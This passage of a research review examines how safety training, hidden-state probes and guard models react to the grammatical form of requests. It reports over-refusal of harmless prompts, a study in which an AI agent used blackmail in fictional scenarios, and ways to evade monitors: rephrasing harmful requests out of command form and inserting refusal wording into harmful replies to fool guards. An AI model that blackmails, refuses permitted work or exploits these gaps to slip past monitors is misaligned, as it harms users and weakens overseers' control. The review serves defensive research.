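Chen and colleagues propose unlearning, which trains on harmful queries without using refusals as the target. The version that worked best pushes the model's hidden states for harmful queries towards random values. After this training, the model answered 10% of unsafe queries given the safe-looking opening and three attempts. It refused 8% of safe queries containing "Share".

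Accuracy on standard tests of answering questions about images fell slightly, by one or two points. The larger drawback is that the model rarely refused unsafe queries. About 94% of its replies to them were irrelevant, and only 5% were refusals. Irrelevant replies keep harmful material from the user, but someone who made an honest, borderline request would get a baffling answer and no explanation.

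### Matching the style of the safety examples

In *When Style Breaks Safety*, Xiao, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2025) studied wording that specifies the kind of text a user wants, such as a list or a poem. They took 2,134 harmful queries from seven public benchmarks and cut each down to the phrase that named the harmful subject. Of 36 models, 32 complied more often with the full query than with the phrase alone.

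Comparing full queries with bare phrases changes the task as well as the grammar, because a bare phrase doesn't tell a model what to produce. A model that responds with a warning or a definition hasn't necessarily detected more harm. The result may therefore still be consistent with the idea that commands attract refusals, even though many of the full queries are commands and the bare phrases aren't.

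Xiao and colleagues' training experiments are easier to interpret. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on harmless requests for lists made it more willing to answer harmful requests for lists, and the same was true of poems. They then added 50 safety examples to 10,000 harmless ones, and compared ordinary safety examples in assorted styles with examples reworded to match the style of the harmless data, which they call SafeStyle.

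| Change in compliance with harmful requests, in points | No safety examples | Assorted styles | Matched style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists | +28.0 | −3.2 | −3.6 |
| Poems | +39.4 | +16.6 | −1.5 |
| Legal documents | +56.7 | +9.6 | −8.6 |
| Dolly, a varied real-world collection | +41.6 | −3.7 | −4.5 |

Matching made a large difference for poems and legal documents but almost none for lists or the varied collection. It seems to matter most when the harmless data is narrow and ordinary safety examples look nothing like it.

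SafeStyle gives the safety examples the same styles as the harmless ones. Applied to grammar, this rule would make most safety examples commands, since most training prompts are commands. The command-only model received close to that, and its failure rate was zero on commands and 85% on the worst form. The mixed model had the reverse problem. The two studies suggest that safety data needs enough examples in the common forms to compete with harmless ones, plus some in rare forms that the harmless data hardly covers. Xiao and colleagues report that SafeStyle remained effective on styles it hadn't seen in training, but they didn't test it on changes of mood.

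### Training past the first words of a reply

Other remedies change what the model learns from the prompts rather than the prompts themselves. Refusal training mostly affects the first few words of a reply, so a model that begins to comply with a harmful request tends to continue. Qi and colleagues therefore trained models on replies that begin to comply with such a request and then switch to a refusal.

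Klerings and colleagues tested a version of Gemma-2 9B that had this training. The gap between commands and the worst form shrank from 25 to 19 points, but with 100 prompts that change could be due to chance. The result makes sense because the method teaches a model to recover after a bad start, while the grammatical problem arises before the reply begins.

Circuit breakers, from Zou and colleagues, instead train a model to divert its hidden states into a region that produces incoherent text when it starts to process something harmful. If models represent harm the same way in every wording, this should work regardless of wording. Klerings and colleagues found that it worked well for harmful commands, but that models mostly responded to other forms of harmful request with ordinary refusals, without setting off the breaker. The models also refused more of the harmless prompts that resemble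 harmful ones.

Circuit breakers cause more over-refusal on some tests than on others. Chua and colleagues found that circuit breakers raised Llama-3.1-8B's refusal rate on XSTest only from 10.9% to 11.3%. The harmless prompts that Klerings and colleagues used may be harder to tell from harmful ones than those in XSTest.

### Tying refusal to the harm signal

Joint refusal would leave a model with a harm signal that refusal doesn't fully use. HARC, the method that Chua and colleagues developed, tries to strengthen that link. During training it measures how closely the hidden state at the end of the instruction lines up with the harmfulness direction, and how closely the one at the end of the prompt lines up with the refusal direction. Calling these two cosine similarities p(harm) and p(refuse), the penalty on a harmful prompt is:

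max(0, m − p(harm)) + max(0, m − p(refuse))

where m is a target that both should reach. Suppose m is 0.5 and a harmful prompt has a harm score of 0.6 but a refusal score of 0.1. The harm term is zero and the refusal term is 0.4, so training raises the refusal score and leaves the harm score alone. On harmless prompts the penalty is for any positive score. A matching pair of terms applies to the model's replies, and a further term keeps its answers to harmless prompts close to the original ones.

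Chua and colleagues compared HARC with ordinary refusal training on the same data, using four types of disguised harmful request:

| Llama-3.1-8B | Disguised harmful requests answered | Harmless XSTest prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 43.0% | 10.9% |
| Ordinary refusal training | 15.7% | 23.9% |
| HARC | 9.2% | 3.5% |

Ordinary training made the model safer but increased false refusals, while HARC reduced both unsafe answers and false refusals. Average scores on five ability tests barely changed. The results were similar for Qwen-2.5-7B.

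HARC strengthens a harm signal that already exists, so it does little where that signal is weak. Requests disguised as computer code looked almost harmless in Llama's hidden states, and HARC reduced compliance with them only from 35% to 29%. People with access to the model's weights could also undo the training with about 160 harmful examples.

Chua and colleagues didn't vary grammatical mood. The harm probe's steady accuracy across forms gives some reason for optimism, but HARC would have little to strengthen when the model doesn't recognise a request as harmful. The harmful prompts used to find the directions came from AdvBench, and the harmless ones came from UltraChat, a collection of chatbot conversations. If commands are more common in AdvBench than in UltraChat, training on the resulting directions could also tie refusal more tightly to grammar.

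### Teaching the reasons for refusing

All these methods require someone to decide which wordings, styles or directions to cover. Klerings and colleagues don't regard varied data as a general solution, because every dataset has some bias and nobody can list all the cues in advance. They suggest grounding refusal in explicit values as one alternative. A model that refuses because of the consequences of complying should rely less on the grammar of the request.

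Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, provide the most direct test of whether reasons help. They split the refusals in a safety dataset into a stock statement ("I'm sorry, but I can't help with that") and an explanation of what is wrong with the request. Then they trained base models on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 safety examples, changing only which parts of the refusal the model saw. For Llama-3.1-8B:

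| Safety replies in training | Harmless XSTest prompts answered | AdvBench harmful prompts answered |
|---|---|---|
| Statement only | 48% | 3% |
| Statement, then explanation | 39% | 2% |
| Explanation, then statement | 60% | 2% |
| Explanation only | 71% | 2% |
| Explanation that names the requested act | 80% | 4% |

When asked how to blow up a balloon, the model trained on statements and explanations apologised and warned about harm, while the model trained only on explanations gave instructions.

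A likely reason is that the same apology can follow any harmful request, so a model can learn to produce it from any available cue. An explanation of why counterfeiting is illegal fits only requests about counterfeiting, so the model has to process the content of the request to produce it. Explanations that name the act gave better results, which supports this.

The improvement came with more compliance on another harmful set, MaliciousInstruct, where the rate rose from 2% with the full replies to 6% with explanations only. For Mistral-7B, it rose from 0% to 6%, and to 8% when the explanations named the act. Kim and Kim tested mainly for false refusals caused by alarming words. They didn't reword the harmful prompts into other grammatical moods, and the examples kept whatever grammatical bias the original dataset had.

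Anthropic has tested whether giving reasons helps in a different setting. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) used fictional scenarios in which an AI agent could reach its goal by unethical means, such as blackmail. Claude Sonnet 4 used such means in 22% of cases. Training on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the assistant behaved well reduced the rate only to 15%. When the replies in those scenarios also discussed the ethical reasons for the choice, the rate fell to 3%.

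The team got a similar result from far less data of a very different kind, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice. It is encouraging that the effect carried over from advising a person to acting as an agent, because that is a much bigger change than going from a command to a question. But the result depended heavily on the quality of the replies, and the rate was 19% without a final step in which Claude rewrote each one to fit Anthropic's written principles for it. The test scenarios also put the model in tempting situations and don't include harmful requests in different wordings.

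Safety reasoning can itself become a habit triggered by surface cues. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) compared a small reasoning model with two versions trained for safety, SafePATH and STAR-1. The original model refused 1.6% of harmless XSTest prompts, while SafePATH refused 41.2% and STAR-1 refused 36.4%. *Reasoning Structure Matters for Safety Alignment of Reasoning Models* (2026) gives an example in which a model trained with STAR-1 to reason from written safety policies refused a harmless request because it contained the word "weed". A model trained to assess whether the request was harmful answered it. The example shows that a model can reason at length and still make the same mistake as one that refuses immediately, but a single example can't establish that assessing intent works better than applying policies.

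Models also do not necessarily act on the safety reasoning they learn. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, found that models trained to imitate a stronger model's safety reasoning could pick up its reasoning patterns and still keep unsafe behaviour from their own base models.

For grammar, the evidence so far is stronger for varied examples, because Klerings and colleagues measured the effect of wording directly. Developers can also combine the two approaches by rewording the prompts and improving the replies. Kutasov and colleagues found that more varied training environments helped alongside better reasons.

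An experiment could train four models, one for each combination of safety prompts (all commands or mixed forms) and replies (stock apologies or explanations that name the act). If explanations make form matter less, the model trained only on commands and explanations should refuse far more than 15% of harmful prompts in the form it refuses least often. If it doesn't, explanations would reduce false alarms without removing the difference in refusal rates between grammatical forms, and developers would still need varied prompts.

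## Monitors that mistake phrasing for harm

Refusal training fails often enough that developers also run monitors, separate systems that look for harmful requests or replies and can block them. A monitor could make up for a model that refuses commands more readily than questions, but only if the monitor doesn't have the same bias. Most monitors also learn from labelled examples, so they can pick up the same kinds of cue.

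### How a monitor reads hidden states

A text monitor is a second language model that reads the conversation. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) points out that a monitor as capable as the model it watches can double the cost of each reply. A probe on the hidden states costs less because the model has to compute those states anyway. Such a probe can score every token as the model writes, according to *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026), so the system can step in before the model finishes a harmful reply.

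Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, built their probes in the usual way. They took up to 500 prompts from a public collection of harmful requests and up to 500 from a collection of everyday ones, ran each through a chat model, and kept the hidden state of the last token at the last layer. Then they trained a support vector machine, a classifier that finds the boundary with the widest gap between two groups, and tested it on the 20% of prompts they had set aside.

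This procedure trains the classifier to separate two groups of hidden states by any difference between them, which need not be harm. The harmful and harmless prompts usually come from different collections, which also differ in length, vocabulary and phrasing. *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* reports that token count alone separates AdvBench's harmful prompts from Alpaca's harmless ones with an AUROC of 0.688. On XSTest, whose safe and unsafe questions resemble one another, the AUROC for token count is only 0.534.

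The toy table from the start of this report shows how a probe can mistake phrasing for harm. Suppose the harmful examples are all questions, at (3, 1), and the harmless ones are all commands, at (1, 3). A probe that subtracts the second number from the first separates them perfectly, giving +2 for every harmful example and −2 for every harmless one. But a harmful command at (3, 3) and a harmless question at (1, 1) both score 0, which is on the boundary. If command form added 3 to the second number instead of 2, a probe trained in the same way would class the harmful command as harmless and the harmless question as harmful.

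### Familiar and unfamiliar prompts

Wang and colleagues tested seven chat models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, with 4 to 72 billion parameters. They report most of their results as "accuracy", but the word means different things in different tests, because some test sets contain only harmful prompts and others only harmless ones:

| Test prompts | What the score counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
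| Harmful and harmless, from the training collections | Prompts classed correctly | Over 98% |
| Harmful, from new collections (HarmBench, AdvBench) | Prompts flagged as harmful | 0% to 43% |
| Harmless, from a new collection (Dolly) | Prompts passed as harmless | 79% to 95% |
| Harmful prompts reworded to ask for something harmless | Prompts passed as harmless | 8% to 37% |
| The same harmless prompts in new phrasing | Prompts passed as harmless | 83% to 100% |
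| Safe XSTest questions | Prompts wrongly flagged | 40% to 80% |

The probes in the second and third rows were trained on Alpaca and either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions, two collections of harmful prompts. Their good result on Dolly is weak evidence that they detect harm, because a probe that classified every prompt as harmless would score 100% there and 0% on the harmful sets. Some probes came close to that. The Gemma-3-27B probe trained on ForbiddenQuestions flagged 10% of the harmless Dolly prompts and none of the harmful HarmBench ones, which is worse than flagging at random.

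Grammatical mood could explain part of this. ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions, as its name suggests, while AdvBench and Alpaca seem to consist mostly of commands. A probe that learned to treat questions as harmful would miss harmful commands, and the probes trained on ForbiddenQuestions caught at most 15% of AdvBench. But Dolly also contains many questions, and these probes flagged only 5% to 11% of it, so they must have relied on something narrower than mood, such as the style of one collection. Wang and colleagues didn't count the questions and commands in their data.

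They also trained naive Bayes classifiers, which add up how typical each word or short phrase is of harmful and of harmless prompts. These classifiers didn't use hidden states, yet they scored between 84% and 100%, mostly above 95%, on data similar to their training data. A probe's high accuracy on such data is therefore not evidence that it detects anything beyond vocabulary. It doesn't show that the probe relies on vocabulary either, since two classifiers can reach the same score using different features.

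### Keeping the sentence and changing the object

In a more direct test, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the dangerous parts of each harmful prompt with harmless ones while keeping the grammar and length the same. For example, a question about making a weapon became a question about making bread. Probes trained on the original prompts still classified 63% to 92% of the harmless versions as harmful.

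Wang and colleagues write in the caption to these results that the probes "maintain high accuracy" on the altered prompts. That is true only if accuracy means the share of prompts still labelled malicious, but the numbers in the table are the share labelled harmless. On either reading, the probes kept labelling prompts malicious after the harm had been removed.

The altered prompts may not all be as harmless as the one about bread. GPT-4o had instructions to choose replacements that sounded or looked like the dangerous words, and one of the sample replacements is the meaningless "lauder clothes". Some of the false alarms may therefore come from dangerous words left in the prompts or from replacements that resemble them, rather than from the sentence frame.

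GPT-4o then rephrased the harmless prompts with a different sentence structure, and the probes classified 83% to 100% of them as harmless. Wang and colleagues conclude that the probes depend heavily on "instructional patterns", the structure and phrasing of a request. This is the paper's strongest evidence that form matters, because the rephrasing changed the probes' classifications but should not have changed the prompts' meaning.

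The earlier tests showed that these probes tend to pass unfamiliar prompts, harmful or not. Rephrasing makes a prompt unfamiliar, so the drop in false alarms may show only that the probes no longer recognised the prompts. There was no comparison with the original harmful prompts rephrased in the same way. If the probes passed those too, then rephrasing stopped them from catching harmful requests as well as from raising false alarms.

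The probes also reacted to words that safe prompts share with harmful ones, flagging 40% to 80% of the safe questions in XSTest. Schwarz's main probes flagged at most 1.2% of the same questions, so such rates depend heavily on the training data and the threshold. Schwarz's harmful examples came from AdvBench, so those probes may have left the XSTest prompts unflagged partly because the prompts are questions.

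### Why other probes hold up across forms

The probe that Klerings and colleagues trained on commands was about 70% accurate on all eight grammatical forms, which seems to conflict with Wang and colleagues' results. The training examples largely explain the difference. Klerings and colleagues used commands on related topics for both the harmful and harmless prompts, so the probe couldn't use mood to tell them apart. This made the task harder, and accuracy on prompts like those in training fell from over 98% to about 70%, but it then stayed about the same when the grammatical form changed.

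Wang and colleagues also found signs that their models could recognise harm that the probes missed. They asked three of the models directly whether each prompt was harmful, and the models judged 96% to 100% of each collection's prompts correctly, including the AdvBench and HarmBench prompts that the probes had missed. Changing the probe's layer or the type of classifier made little difference.

This comparison suggests that the probe's training data is the main cause of its errors, but not the only one. Answering a question about harm requires extra computation, so the answer may not be present in the hidden state of a model that is only preparing to reply. Wang and colleagues also report these judgements only for ordinary collections of harmful and harmless prompts, and don't report whether the models could recognise the altered prompts as harmless.

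An experiment on a property other than harm shows how much a probe's training examples can matter. Some researchers train probes to detect whether a model represents a prompt as a test or as a real user's request. Tests usually look like exam questions and user requests usually look like chat, so format and purpose are correlated. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, trained a probe on Llama-3.1-8B with such examples, then rewrote real users' requests as exam questions. The probe classified 94.5% of them as tests. Training on all four combinations of format and purpose reduced this error rate to 7.2%.

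The second figure somewhat overstates how well the method works. The new probe was trained on examples from all four groups, while the old one was tested on two groups missing from its training data. The new probe may have learned to recognise the four sources instead of the purpose behind the requests. Testing it on a fifth source would help settle this.

Schwarz's 70 pairs of similarly phrased requests, one harmful and one harmless, give the closest equivalent for harm. Schwarz set each probe's threshold to catch about 95% of harmful requests from AdvBench, then tested the probes on the pairs. They caught 94% to 100% of the harmful requests but also blocked 69% to 99% of the harmless ones. Other types of probe trained on the same broad data blocked at most 21% of the harmless requests but caught only 20% to 67% of the harmful ones.

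Training on matched pairs raised the probe's AUROC to between 0.980 and 0.995 on pairs left out of training. Training on the same pairs improved word-count classifiers almost as much, to about 0.955.

### Do hidden states beat the text?

A developer may have little reason to read a model's hidden states if a text classifier detects harm nearly as well. In *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026) compared 38 ways of reading hidden states on 15 open models. Their 2,248 test prompts were existing requests reworded to look more or less harmful than they were, using changes such as question form, slang, misspellings and persuasive framing.

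On familiar prompts, the probes had an AUROC of at least 0.998. On the reworded ones, the median for Latent Guard, the detector from Zhao and colleagues, fell to 0.62. A word-count classifier with more training data reached 0.75, while the same data raised Latent Guard only to 0.65. An ordinary linear probe reached 0.809, but a classifier using sentence embeddings from a separate small model reached 0.794 without access to the chat model.

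AUROC doesn't show how many harmful requests a monitor would catch in use, because a monitor can always catch more by flagging more. Mishra and colleagues therefore set each threshold so that the monitor flagged exactly as many harmless prompts as the model itself refused, which was about one in 22. The table gives the median share of harmful reworded prompts that each method caught:

| Method | Harmful prompts caught |
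|---|---|
| Latent Guard as published, at the end of the instruction | 23% |
| Word-count classifier | 24% |
| Linear probe, at the end of the instruction | 31% |
| The model's own refusals | 32% |
| Llama Guard 3, a separate safety classifier | 40% |
| Latent Guard's method, at the end of the prompt | 44% |

The last row mostly measures refusal, although it looks like a success for hidden states. Mishra and colleagues looked at prompts that one model refused and another answered. A reading that reflected only the prompt should rank those prompts the same way in both models. The rankings nearly matched when the readings were taken at the end of the instruction, but at the end of the prompt, each model's reading tended to follow that model's own decision to refuse or answer.

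Much of the gain over refusal came from replies that the team's phrase-matching rule counted as answers. A separate audit of 135 such replies to harmful prompts found that only 13 gave harmful help. Most of the others were partial answers, cleaned-up answers or refusals with unusual wording.

This is a serious drawback for a monitor meant to catch what refusal misses. If a change of grammar makes a model less likely to refuse, it will probably also lower a monitor score that tracks refusal, and the monitor will be weakest on the requests where the developer needs it most. Mishra and colleagues don't report question form separately from the other surface changes, so their results don't show how large this effect would be for question form alone.

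Probes on hidden states can still outperform text classifiers. With 2,000 training examples per class, the linear probe ranked persuasively framed requests better than the sentence classifier did in all 15 models. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes on XSTest that beat text-only classifiers there by 0.15 to 0.20 in AUROC. On 2,474 prompts from other sources, the advantage ranged from 0.03 to 0.20, and the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the prompts that only sounded harmful. Training on XSTest's matched vocabulary didn't stop the probes from reacting to alarming language elsewhere.

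### What a benchmark of commands can hide

A monitor that responds to form can still look excellent if the benchmark uses only one form. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of harmful commands but only 30% of harmful requests in any other form. On a benchmark made up entirely of commands, it scores 90%. What it catches in use depends on how people phrase their requests:

share caught = (share of commands × 0.9) + (share of other forms × 0.3)

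Šekrst and Karlić found that 28% of the directives in their 2025 sample were commands. If harmful requests had the same mix, which is uncertain, the monitor would catch 0.28 × 0.9 + 0.72 × 0.3 = 0.468, or 47%. The table compares this monitor with another that catches 60% of harmful requests whatever their form:

| Commands among harmful requests | Form-sensitive monitor | Even monitor |
|---|---|---|
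| 100% (the benchmark) | 90% | 60% |
| 50% | 60% | 60% |
| 28% | 47% | 60% |
| 0% | 30% | 60% |

A developer who relied on the benchmark would choose the form-sensitive monitor, although the even one catches more harmful requests whenever fewer than half of them are commands. An attacker who noticed this weakness would avoid commands altogether, as in the last row.

Tests of the models themselves show a similar problem. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) compares five wordings of the same harmful requests. On average, testing with one wording revealed 53% of the unsafe behaviour that all five revealed together, and testing with three revealed 85%. Some of that increase would come from making more attempts, so the fair comparison is with five attempts at a single wording.

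### Guards that trust the wording of a refusal

Text monitors can also learn from form. Guard models are language models trained to label requests, replies or both as safe or unsafe. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang and colleagues, 2026) examined two datasets used to train guards that read replies. In WildGuardMix, all 10,651 refusals of harmful prompts had the label "unharmful". In GR-Train, only 114 of 19,750 refusals had the label "harmful".

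Most refusals are harmless, so these labels aren't mistakes. But a reply can contain both refusal wording and harmful material, and the guards' training data included almost no such replies. Feng and colleagues tested nine guards by adding refusal wording to harmful replies and leaving the harmful content unchanged.

Adding a refusal phrase changed WildGuard's verdict from harmful to unharmful on 38% of the 282 harmful replies in one test set, counting a reply if any of three phrases had this effect. WildGuard had originally detected only 67% of those replies, so it lost more than half of its correct detections. Adding unrelated sentences changed its verdict on fewer than 1%. Two guards trained on data with a wider variety of safe replies lost only 5% to 6% with the refusal phrases, about as many as they lost with the unrelated sentences. This pattern is consistent with the imbalance in the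 training data causing the problem, though the guards also differ in other ways.

Feng and colleagues reduced the effect without retraining by finding the attention heads and neurons that contributed to it and switching them off. The average loss across seven guards fell from 16% to 3%. The guards remained nearly as good at recognising real refusals, which suggests that a guard can recognise the form of a refusal without treating it as proof of safety.

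This weakness may also explain why WildGuard misclassified some compliant replies as refusals when Klerings and colleagues used it to measure the effect of grammar.

### Probes in production

The most detailed account of a monitor close to deployment comes from Google DeepMind, where Kramár and colleagues developed probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their findings informed the probes that Google now runs on Gemini. Their training data included harmless questions written to resemble attacks, such as requests to explain a well-known security breach. They report errors separately for nine kinds of input instead of relying on one overall score. The table compares four of these for the probe they selected and for Gemini 2.5 Flash used as a text monitor:

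| Error | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short requests wrongly flagged | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security questions wrongly flagged | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Short attack requests missed | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attack requests rewritten by another model, missed | 42.5% | 20.7% |

On plainly worded requests, the probe did about as well as the language model at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Rewriting the attacks raised the probe's miss rate to five times its original level and Gemini's to about two and a half times. Because the rewriting changed far more than grammar, the result is weak evidence about the effect of grammatical mood. It does show that a probe with carefully chosen training data can still be more sensitive to wording than a language model that reads the text. Kramár and colleagues also checked that replies to the rewritten requests were still harmful, which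 tests of rewording often don't do.

Combining the two monitors gave the lowest error. The probe classifies the clear cases and passes the uncertain ones, about 8% of the total, to Gemini. This helps with reworded attacks only when the rewording leaves the probe's score uncertain. If the rewording leads the probe to classify the request as harmless with high confidence, the request never reaches Gemini. Developers should therefore check what scores the probe gives reworded attacks, not only how many it misses.

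None of the main test sets varies only the grammatical form of a request. Kramár and colleagues' system of separate error rates could easily include such a test by also dividing the prompts by form.

### Rules for training and testing a monitor

The training data should contain harmful and harmless requests in the same mix of forms. If 80% of the harmful examples are commands, 80% of the harmless ones should be too, and every form that users write should appear in both groups. Developers can check this by training a simple classifier on only sentence type, length and opening word. If the classifier predicts the harm labels better than chance, the monitor can use the same cues.

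Developers should also train a word-count classifier on the same examples to find out how much the hidden states add. Matched examples also help in choosing which layer to probe. In *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, layer 13 of Qwen2.5-7B was best for separating harmful prompts from unrelated harmless ones, but layer 23 was best when the harmless prompts resembled unsafe ones. A developer who used only the easier comparison would have chosen the wrong layer for the harder one.

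For each form of request, test results should give the share of harmful requests the monitor catches and the share of harmless ones it flags, using the same threshold for every form. Both figures are needed because the two kinds of error can offset each other in an overall score. Each form also needs enough prompts to make these rates reliable. With 100 harmful questions, a measured catch rate of 30% could easily be 9 points too high or too low.

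*Guarding the Meaning* (2025) tests guard models on paraphrases and counts how often at least one paraphrase of a text changes the model's safety label. This measure reveals inconsistency even when the errors cancel out in the averages. The count rises with the number of paraphrases per text, so developers should report both.

A monitor should also measure force and harm separately. One probe would estimate what the user is doing, such as giving an order, asking a question or quoting somebody else, and would be trained on equal shares of harmful and harmless requests in each group. Another would estimate harm, with the forms balanced in the same way. "Translate this song" and "Can you translate this song?" should then get different scores from the first probe but the same score from the second. Forcing the two directions to be at right angles isn't enough, because FrameShield's framing vectors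 still carried information about the goal.

The reading for force could help set the threshold for an alarm, but it shouldn't cancel one, because dangerous instructions can be just as usable when someone only quotes them. Suppose harmful and harmless questions both score half a point lower on the harm probe than the corresponding commands. With a single threshold, the monitor would miss more harmful questions than harmful commands. Lowering the threshold by half a point for questions would give both forms the same error rates, without retraining the probe.

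This correction works only if changing the form shifts all the scores by about the same amount. If the probe can't rank harmful questions above harmless ones, no threshold will separate them. Nobody appears to have published a test of a monitor with separate readings for force and harm, but the eight-form prompts from Klerings and colleagues would provide most of the material for one.
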